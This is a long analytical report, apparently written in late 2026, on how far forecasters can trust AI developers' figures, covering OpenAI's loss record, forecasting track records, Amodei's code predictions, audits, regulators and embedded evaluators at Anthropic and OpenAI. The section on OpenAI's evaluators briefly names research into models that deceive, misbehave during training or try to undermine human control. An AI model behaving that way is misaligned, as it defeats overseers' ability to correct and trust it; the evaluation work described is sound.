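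gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this reading OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the saved-up research and then used computing power that it already had. gw called this the hypothesis to beat and thought METR should have included it. GPT-5.5's loss fits the idea, since it was similar to that of GPT-4.5, a larger model that OpenAI had released in early 2025. Some of the fall in 2026 only recovered ground that OpenAI had reached before.

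A one-time catch-up changes a forecast much less than a permanently faster rate, because it shifts the trend line by a fixed amount, as a constant error does, while the effect of a faster rate grows over time. In *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a commenter made the same distinction about an earlier jump in METR's time horizons. The commenter estimated that the jump would bring the long-term trend forward by less than a year if reinforcement learning was only catching up with pretraining in scale.

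The table shows how long OpenAI would need to lower its loss by another 0.1 under different assumptions. The middle row averages the two lines over the four years from late 2022, as a forecaster might after accepting gw's explanation.

| Assumed rate | Fall per year | Time to fall by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2026 | 0.022 | 4.5 years |
| Average over the whole period | about 0.047 | 2.1 years |
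| Since February 2026 | 0.156 | 8 months |

The newest trend line can't continue for long in any case. If METR's fit is right, OpenAI's best loss is now about 0.78, so a steady fall of 0.156 a year would bring it to zero in about five years. Zero loss would require predicting code perfectly, which is impossible because programmers make arbitrary choices. Nobody knows how low the loss can go, and Pachocki himself lists this among the measure's difficulties, according to Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*.

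Epoch's and METR's broader capability indices don't show the same break from trend as OpenAI's loss. On 5 December METR researchers suggested that this may be because models differ in how much they benefit from producing more tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR presents this as a hypothesis in a note that had less review than its usual research. If it is wrong, the simplest alternative is that OpenAI's loss has improved much faster than its models' usefulness.

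### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but objected to basing a limit on it. The Japanese news site oaoage summarises his three reasons: loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, developers can change the number by adjusting how they train or test, and a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

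The first reason matters most for forecasting. Kaplan compared losses with scores on a capability index called AECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Loss hardly changed from GPT-4o to o3, while the index rose 22 points. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored 12 points below o3. Three Claude Sonnet models with nearly identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140. A forecaster who relied on loss alone would have missed most of the progress of 2024 and early 2025.

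Loss is a better guide to scores when the models being compared had a similar second stage of training. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both came before OpenAI's heavy use of reinforcement learning in those product lines, and the one with the lower loss scored 10 points higher. But one pair of models isn't enough to establish how many points a given fall in loss adds.

Larsen and colleagues, who are outside Anthropic, support Kaplan's point about moving the number. They note that somebody could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary text would be terrible because it would give Z almost no probability. They still think perplexity limits would do some good alongside other measures. Kaplan's third reason concerns incentives under a limit, and has little bearing on whether past losses help predict future models.

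Perplexity also has a more basic weakness. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, proves that for a wide class of language models, if a model is confident and correct on a long enough input, there is another input that it gets wrong with a log-perplexity close to zero. This can happen because log-perplexity is an average over all tokens. If a model gives one correct token in a 10,000-token program a probability of only 1 percent, that adds less than 0.0005 to the average loss, though one wrong token can stop the program from running.

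### What outsiders can check

Anyone can repeat METR's calculation, because OpenAI published the figure for each model. Outsiders can also test the finished models and compare their scores with the losses, as Kaplan did. They can't recompute the losses, because OpenAI keeps its test code private and customers get the finished models instead of the versions that came straight out of pretraining.

Resolving several doubts about the record therefore depends on OpenAI. The company admits that its test sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase considers that possible but unlikely, and also asks whether OpenAI corrected for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how it splits text into tokens.

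That change could matter because the loss is an average per token. If the new method splits the same code into 10 percent fewer tokens and the model predicts the code as a whole equally well, a loss of 0.90 becomes 1.00. An uncorrected jump of 0.1 would hide more than four years of progress at the pre-2026 rate, making the earlier trend look too flat and the acceleration too large. The 10 percent is only an example, and OpenAI may have corrected for the change.

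Training data could also account for some of the fall. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had improved computing efficiency 12-fold and better model designs had improved it 3.7-fold. They compared the models on simple question-answering tests because loss on one fixed dataset doesn't fairly compare models trained on different data. OpenAI's measure is loss on one fixed dataset of code. If the company put more code into its training mix in 2026, the loss on that dataset would fall faster than the models' general ability improved.

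Raschka wanted to see the same chart plotted against the computing used for training, which would help separate the effects of better methods from those of bigger budgets. The comparison with Anthropic's record is also limited. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

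A developer can make its loss figures easier to trust by publishing a prediction before training, as the open-source project Marin did. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the team predicted a loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, and that the finished model's loss was lower. OpenAI released its record only after the loss had fallen. Marin's loss cannot be compared with OpenAI's because the test data differ.

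## Should forecasters discount what AI developers say?

Forecasters should discount some of what AI developers say, but not by a fixed percentage. Developers' precise measurements have mostly held up, while two well-known targets, for ChatGPT's users and for AI's share of Anthropic's code, were met seven or eight months late. Outside experts have also made large errors, usually by expecting too little from AI. Discounting every company figure would have made some of those errors worse.

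### Three views of developers' figures

The argument for discounting developers' claims starts with their financial incentives, since a company that is raising money gains when investors expect fast progress. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology blogger, quotes The Economist's suspicion that companies may make some of the grandest claims "with at least one eye on marketing". On this view, forecasters should assume that a number they can't check errs in the seller's favour, and should ask people with less at stake instead. The Economist was writing about one attempt to do this, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects forecasts from scientists, economists and "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate predictions.

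Naam takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks outsiders extrapolated from benchmarks because they had nothing better, and that they should switch to data on real work now that OpenAI and Google have begun to publish it. He criticizes Anthropic for publishing too little. Outsiders have mostly been able to reproduce reported benchmark scores, which supports his view. He also relies on figures that make the companies' models look worse than outsiders had estimated, and companies have less reason to invent those.

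*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, trusts some types of claim more than others. It accepts specific and precise claims in Anthropic's system cards, the technical documents that accompany a new model, because more safeguards against falsehood apply to them. It puts little trust in offhand remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, even on simple factual questions.

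### Outsiders expected too little

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 domain experts and superforecasters. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. Three were about benchmark scores: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

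| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

One generation of better models raised all the scores, so it is fairer to count these four events as one or two big surprises than as four. If they were unrelated, the chance of all four happening would be 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts'.

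The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts' median forecast had been $3.50 and the superforecasters' $4.50. So they weren't pessimistic about technology in general, and it isn't safe to assume that outsiders underestimate progress in fields other than AI. Individual forecasters also did no better than an algorithm that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly.

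An earlier contest had a similar result. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023, and both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress. By the second year, the machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

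Neither contest collected participants' opinions of developers' claims, so neither directly tests whether forecasters should discount them. But the results do show that independence from the companies doesn't make a forecast accurate.

By 2025, forecasters who followed AI closely had become good at predicting benchmark results but not revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people's answers to a survey from around the end of 2024. Most had worked in or studied AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

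| Question | Figure given to forecasters | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The starting figure for revenue was out of date because it used OpenAI's sales from August 2024. A better figure would have been $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which from $6.4 billion gives at most $19.2 billion, but it grew 4.8-fold. Forecasters who had first cut the companies' figures by 20 percent to allow for exaggeration would have predicted at most about $15 billion, which would have been less accurate.

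The $30.4 billion is also a vendor-reported figure, and it mixes gross and net accounting. But OpenAI, which reports net revenue, accounted for about $21 billion of it. Putting the remaining roughly $9 billion on a net basis would lower the total by less than $1 billion, far less than the miss.

Even people paid to measure AI have sometimes been too cautious. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made forecasts for 2025 that were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue, according to a post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. In January 2026 she forecast that the best model's time horizon at 50 percent success would rise from about 5 hours to 24 by the end of the year. In March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that a model released since then already had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. The estimate was very uncertain, with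 a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, but she thought her forecast looked much too conservative.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), LEAP's panel forecast the longest time horizon any AI model would reach at 80 percent success by the end of 2026. The median expert expected 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. Before the survey closed that spring, METR measured Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours.

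### A billion users, seven months late

Developers have tended to be too optimistic. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to have a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. It announced a billion active users on 31 July 2026, according to the Korean news report *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (문, 2026). An AFP report in Pakistan's Express Tribune gives the target date as early 2026, which would make the delay a little shorter.

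OpenAI reached its goal seven months late, but the goal was not far off. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and 900 million in February 2026. If the count rose steadily, it stood at about 860 million at New Year, so the goal was about 16 percent too high. At the growth rate of the previous August and September, about 6 percent a month, OpenAI would have closed that gap in less than three months. It took seven because growth had slowed to about 2 percent a month.

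*ChatGPT штурмует отметку в 1 млрд пользователей в неделю* (Darth Sahara, 2026) says this was also an internal goal, which became public through a report by The Information. Managers often set goals they only half expect to meet, to make people try harder. A forecaster who treats a leaked goal as what the company expects will usually be too optimistic, even though the company hasn't deceived anybody.

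### Amodei's forecast about code

In March 2025 Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. He didn't say whose code he meant, and the most charitable reading is that he meant Anthropic's own.

Redwood Research checked a little over seven months later, in October 2025, and thought the forecast had failed. Based on conversations with staff and public remarks, Redwood estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. Amodei had just told an interviewer that the 90 percent prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, which is the answer journalists reported. When the interviewer asked whether that meant all of the company's code, he said it was true on many teams, "not uniformly".

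Anthropic has since given better figures, and they depend on what counts as code.

| Date | Source | AI's share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Redwood Research's estimate | About 50% | Lines merged at Anthropic |
| October 2025 | Redwood Research's estimate | Closer to 90% than 50% | All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once |
| January 2026 | Boris Cherny, head of Claude Code | "Pretty much 100%" | Anthropic, definition not given |
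| January 2026 | Anthropic spokesperson | 70–90% | Anthropic, definition not given |
| January 2026 | Study in *Science* | About 29% | Python functions by US programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing site |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | More than 80% | Lines merged at Anthropic |

The three January figures come from Nolan (2026), *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*. Redwood Research's rule would predict the gap between Cherny's social media post and the spokesperson's answer. The May figure of 80 percent comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which explains in a footnote why it is lower than the 90 percent that the company's leaders quote. The leaders' figure includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80 percent covers only merged lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude.

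The May figure of 80 percent is probably too low. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote only 80 percent of that, the other 20 percent would be 1.6 times as much as an engineer merged in 2024, but staff say they now write much less by hand. If engineers write no more by hand than in 2024, machines must produce at least seven-eighths of the total, or 87.5 percent. So Amodei's 90 percent was roughly right for Anthropic by May 2026, eight months after his deadline.

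Amodei's forecast was much less accurate for programming in general, at least at first. Only 29 percent of American Python functions in the *Science* study came from AI, and Microsoft and Salesforce had reported figures of around 30 percent. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a blog post written a year after the forecast, guessed that AI might by then be writing 90 percent or more of new lines of code worldwide, and called Amodei's remarks "too facile" rather than wrong.

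That guess isn't absurd. GitHub recorded about a billion code submissions in 2025 and by mid-2026 was on course for 14 billion a year, according to Anthropic. If people kept submitting a billion a year and AI submitted the rest, AI's share would be 13 out of 14, or 93 percent. But that share can mean little, because AI can reach it by producing a lot of code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

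A forecaster who wants to know how much AI speeds up programmers needs a different number. Suppose engineers used to spend a share *w* of their time writing code, and AI takes over a share *c* of that at no cost in time. Then they work faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *w* × *c*).

With *w* at 40 percent and *c* at 90 percent, the result is about 1.6. Redwood Research also guessed that the gain was less than twofold, because AI lets people easily generate a lot of very low-value code. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in lines of code "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity. In a poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent guessed they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

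### Goals that a company marks itself

In autumn 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would have an "automated research intern" by September 2026. On 6 September OpenAI announced that it had one. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had chosen the goal, defined it, taken the measurements and graded itself.

The definition covers "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Naam reads OpenAI's own data on its internal work as showing that its models' horizon at 80 percent success was around 12 minutes that month. Both can be true because the definition gives no success rate, so a system that sometimes finishes a three-day task satisfies it. The 12 minutes describes what the models do reliably on messy work. But the two would lead to very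 different forecasts, and Altman's sounds far more impressive.

Another of Amodei's predictions falls due by January 2027. In January 2026 he said that the industry might be six to twelve months from AI doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish. As with his earlier prediction, the wording leaves plenty of room for argument about whether it came true, because he said "might" and "most or all".

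The developers' predictions here came true later than predicted, and the outsiders' forecasts were mostly too low. Averaging the two wouldn't make sense because they cover different questions. Nobody asked Amodei in 2022 for the chance of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, and his forecast might have been no better than the superforecasters'.

### Data from inside the companies

Forecasters can follow Naam's advice to use developers' data and still disagree about what to forecast. In November 2026, two groups of outsiders used evidence from inside the companies and drew opposite conclusions.

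*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. The forecasters work at the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of very rapid AI progress, and even they called this "very unexpected". All of them now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, the one who expected it soonest had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

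Eleven days later, Naam used OpenAI's and Google's figures to argue that such forecasts were badly wrong. The difference may come partly from the companies covered, since he had little Anthropic data, but it also comes from the kinds of figures used. METR estimated the speed of a whole company's research, which depends on computing power, staff and AI together, while Naam looked at the length of tasks that models finish reliably. Thousands of short tasks done quickly could speed up a company a good deal.

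METR's estimate is also imprecise. METR would not have been surprised by any value from 1.3 to 3, and at 1.3 the case for 2027 would be much weaker. Outsiders can't narrow the range themselves because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

### How similar is this to Facebook?

Publishers had to trust Facebook's averages or do without them. Claims about AI capability are much easier to check. Kinniment and colleagues based METR's November assessment on public models, and a business that doubts a benchmark score can try the model on its own work for a week. An inflated score might win a developer some trials, but the developer would struggle to keep a customer whose work the model does badly.

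The comparison fits user counts much better. Only OpenAI holds ChatGPT's logs, so someone deciding whether to build an app for its users, or a data centre to serve them, depends on OpenAI's figures about as much as a publisher depended on the vendor's in 2015. The same is true of figures on how much AI speeds up a developer's own research. Revenue figures fall somewhere in between, because securities law discourages false ones.

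Facebook's executives were also predicting the contents of a feed they controlled, and Anthropic similarly controls how much of its code Claude writes. Redwood Research suspects that Anthropic's staff may use AI as much as possible partly to test the product and learn how to use it. That makes Amodei's forecast easier to fulfil at Anthropic, and a worse guide to how much code AI will write at a bank or a hospital.

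### Reasons to understate

Developers may exaggerate, but they may also say too little, most obviously because they use new models before outsiders can test them.

In March 2026 Anthropic was polling its research staff about their work with Mythos Preview. When LEAP opened its survey on 20 April, the longest time horizon METR had published at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours. On 8 May METR put Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The public figure in April was about half that of a model Anthropic's staff were already using, although Anthropic had published no false numbers. The gap is one doubling, or roughly four months of progress at the recent pace.

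A company may also play down risks. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI research and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR considered the report's survey of how staff used the model weak evidence about risk because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up AI research substantially. Anthropic's safety document may have understated how much AI speeds up AI research, while its chief executive's remarks overstated it, so a single discount can't correct both.

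Competitors are another reason for silence, and the one that Anthropic gave for redacting METR's evidence.

Forecasters can be too suspicious of developers. In the survey for 2025, many respondents expected developers to avoid publishing high scores on Cybench, since a model that is good at hacking invites scrutiny. Epoch AI thinks this is one reason they forecast a score of 62 percent when the result was 82 percent. Respondents also gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical and biological risk from medium to high, which it did. Epoch AI attributes a small part of that error to the same suspicion, and more of it to respondents underestimating the models' grasp of biology.

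### Famous failures and a series that lasted

Facebook's averages and UUNET's traffic claim are remembered because they were wrong. They can show how a vendor's figure misleads people, but not how often that happens.

Suppose planners rely on 1,000 vendor-reported series and 50 turn out to be badly wrong. Journalists and lawyers write up 40 of those 50 but only 5 of the 950 sound ones, because accurate numbers are less newsworthy. Someone who learns from the written-up cases will find that 40 out of 45, or 89 percent, failed, when the true rate is 5 percent. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the bias would run in this direction as long as failures are written up more often than successes.

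The same bias affects the predictions. Writers revisited Amodei's remark about code because it was dramatic, and a dull forecast that came true would have attracted less attention.

Intel's transistor counts are an example of a vendor's series that held up. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. By 1975 he had co-founded Intel, and he changed the forecast to a doubling about every two years. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971, and one of its main desktop chips had about 1.4 billion in 2012. That is 19.2 doublings in 41 years, or one every 2.1 years.

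Someone who suspected a sales pitch and assumed that transistor counts doubled every three years would have expected about 30 million transistors on a chip in 2012, when the actual number was nearly 50 times higher. The error from underestimating a growth rate compounds over time, just as the error from overestimating it did for people who believed UUNET.

Intel's figures had two advantages that many AI figures lack. Anyone could buy a chip and examine it under a microscope, and a transistor is easier to define than an active user. The forecast also helped make itself true, because chipmakers and their suppliers planned new factories around it. But in 2015 Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said the interval had stretched to about two and a half years.

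## Which outside checks exist, and how can buyers and governments use them?

Auditors check publicly traded companies' annual accounts, and outsiders can rerun many benchmarks. But nobody outside OpenAI or Google checks how many people use their chatbots or how many tokens their models process. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting evaluators work inside the companies to study safety and the pace of research, but the companies can remove confidential evidence from the evaluators' reports. Buyers and governments still have to do much of the checking themselves, though most of the useful tests cost little.

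### Newspaper circulation audits

In 1914 American advertisers, ad agencies and publishers set up the Audit Bureau of Circulations, because newspapers charged for ads according to how many copies they sold and often exaggerated the number. Each paper reported its paid sales every six months, using a definition of a paid copy that the members had agreed on, and the bureau's auditors checked these reports against the paper's records. A century later, advertisers who bought Facebook video had to rely on Facebook's own definition of what it measured, and no auditor checked its figures.

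The audits failed badly in 2004, when Newsday, its Spanish-language sister paper Hoy, the Chicago Sun-Times and The Dallas Morning News admitted that they had overstated their circulation. Up to 50,000 of the roughly 480,000 weekday sales that the Sun-Times reported were false, an inflation factor of up to about 1.12. Tribune, which owned Newsday and Hoy, set aside $90 million to compensate advertisers, and nine people who had worked for the two papers pleaded guilty.

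The auditors had relied on records from the newspapers, and some staff had falsified those records. An audit can show that a total matches the records, but not that the records are genuine. The audits may still have limited the exaggeration, since doubling a paper's reported circulation would have meant forging far more records than raising it by a tenth.

An audit of ChatGPT's users would probably work better than this. It would be hard to fake the logs of hundreds of millions of visits without OpenAI's engineers noticing. A more likely problem is a generous definition of a user, which an auditor with access to the logs could easily detect.

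### Accredited advertising metrics

After congressional hearings in 1963, American broadcasters and advertisers set up a similar body for television ratings, now called the Media Rating Council. Accounting firms audit a measurement company's methods, and the council's members, who include buyers and sellers of advertising, decide whether to accredit each metric.

The council's main sanction is to withdraw its accreditation, which has little effect if buyers have no alternative. In 2021 it suspended accreditation of Nielsen's national television ratings after Nielsen undercounted viewers during the pandemic. Networks and advertisers mostly kept using the ratings, and Nielsen regained its accreditation in 2023.

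Facebook agreed to an audit by the council in February 2017, five months after it apologised for inflated viewing times. The following year the council accredited its count of served impressions, or ads sent to a device, but not its measures of how long people watched. In 2020 The Wall Street Journal reported that the council had warned Facebook it could be denied accreditation, partly because of how it measured video ads. So a company can truthfully advertise that it has accredited metrics even if the one a buyer cares about isn't accredited.

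OpenAI now sells advertising to more than 100,000 companies. These advertisers have the same reason to want an audited user count as newspaper advertisers had in 1914, and they have more power than forecasters to get one.

### What company accounts cover

Auditors examine a company's financial statements but not the other numbers in a prospectus, such as Anthropic's count of large customers. However, under US law, investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue over an important false statement in the prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. A customer count in a prospectus is therefore more trustworthy than the same count in a launch announcement.

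This protection applies only to companies that file. OpenAI's revenue figures still come from announcements, leaks and investor documents that the public can't read.

### Action against false AI claims

Regulators have also punished companies, most of them small, for false claims about AI, usually after customers had paid. In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI.

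In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, brought a case against Workado. The company had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. The Commission said that independent testing found it 53 percent accurate on general text, barely better than tossing a coin. Workado settled. According to the Commission, the company had built the tool to classify academic writing, so buyers checking blog posts were relying on a test of the wrong kind of text.

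In 2024 the attorney general of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI system for summarising patients' records. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The attorney general called its accuracy claims probably inaccurate, and Pieces denied wrongdoing. A hospital could have questioned the number before buying. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* summaries is

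(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*).

To be 95 percent sure that the error rate is below *p*, a tester must check about 3/*p* summaries and find no errors. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, that means 300,000 summaries, or 25,000 hours of work if a clinician takes five minutes to check each one. A good first question would have been how many summaries the company had checked.

### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can demand documents from a developer. If those aren't enough, or if it suspects a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

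These powers are mainly useful for questions about risk and legal compliance. The Commission doesn't routinely rerun the benchmarks in launch announcements, and the AI Act doesn't require anyone to audit user or revenue figures.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, does cover user numbers. Online platforms and search engines must publish their average monthly users in the EU and, where they can, should count a person once even if that person uses both the website and the app. OpenAI reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025. Services with more than 45 million such users can face stricter rules, including yearly independent audits, so companies have a reason to keep this count low and the count they advertise high. A planner with both figures can expect the true number to be between them if they cover the same service. OpenAI's figures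 don't, because the EU figure covers only the search feature and the advertised one covers ChatGPT worldwide.

### Government testing institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test leading models, often before release, concentrating on dangerous abilities such as hacking. They mostly rely on developers to volunteer early access, but they can test public models without permission. In 2025 the American centre found that one US model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best model to reach similar performance on 13 benchmarks. Buyers who compared only the price per token would have missed this, because DeepSeek was famous for low prices.

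Governments have interests too. The American centre is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American companies, so its comparisons with Chinese models should be checked against a second source. The condition of the institutes is also a concern. In April 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that the American centre was about to get a new director.

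### METR's work inside Anthropic

Before 2026, outside evaluators mostly got early versions of a model to test shortly before its release. OpenAI has arranged such tests since GPT-4. An embedded evaluator, by contrast, works inside the company and has access to training records, internal documents and staff.

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The METR team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. They didn't try the unreleased models, as Brinsa noted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), so the benchmark scores they analysed were still Anthropic's.

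Anthropic then expanded the arrangement, announcing in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. The team has six members, and Anthropic can't veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can, however, require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

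METR's access has produced useful corrections. For example, Anthropic's February risk report summarised a staff survey, and METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based that judgment on evidence that wasn't in the report.

In its August report, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also thought a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", though both were accurate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk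 Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Outside estimates can still depend on vendor metrics. METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast relies partly on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index. Bot Mutiny reported that AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. News stories had less room for these details. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opened with "around twice as quickly". METR's range runs from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, so progress that used to take three years would take between 12 and about 28 months.

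Anthropic could redact anything in METR's assessment that wasn't already public. METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than silent editing, but readers still had to rely on METR's judgement, in its words, "much more than would be ideal". According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that outsiders would find it harder to check METR's conclusions, but said the missing details were commercially sensitive.

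### The evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026. Each organisation has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What it will study | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce | OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour | Can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
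| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control | Can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour during one large training run, and OpenAI's monitoring | OpenAI chooses the run |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the pilot. Transluce's staff get six weeks, and OpenAI must approve each staff member. They can request more access, which OpenAI may refuse, and they will publish what they requested and what they received. OpenAI sees the report first and can request redactions of non-public information. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full version.

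Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months and considers its right to explain its working conditions essential, according to its report *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo said in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that OpenAI may not ask it to remove a finding simply because the finding is unfavourable.

Critics replied that Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently fired from its safety staff, called the promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI said that no standards for embedded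 evaluation exist yet and it expected to deepen the relationships.

Within three weeks Apollo and OpenAI were publicly disagreeing about the scope. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the scope as "one part of one model's training", according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes reported in *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) that researchers at Nightingale thought the limits might stop Apollo from reaching a definite finding. Outsiders can't tell who is right about the agreement, and they know about the dispute only because Apollo had insisted on the right to discuss its conditions.

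### Who pays the evaluators

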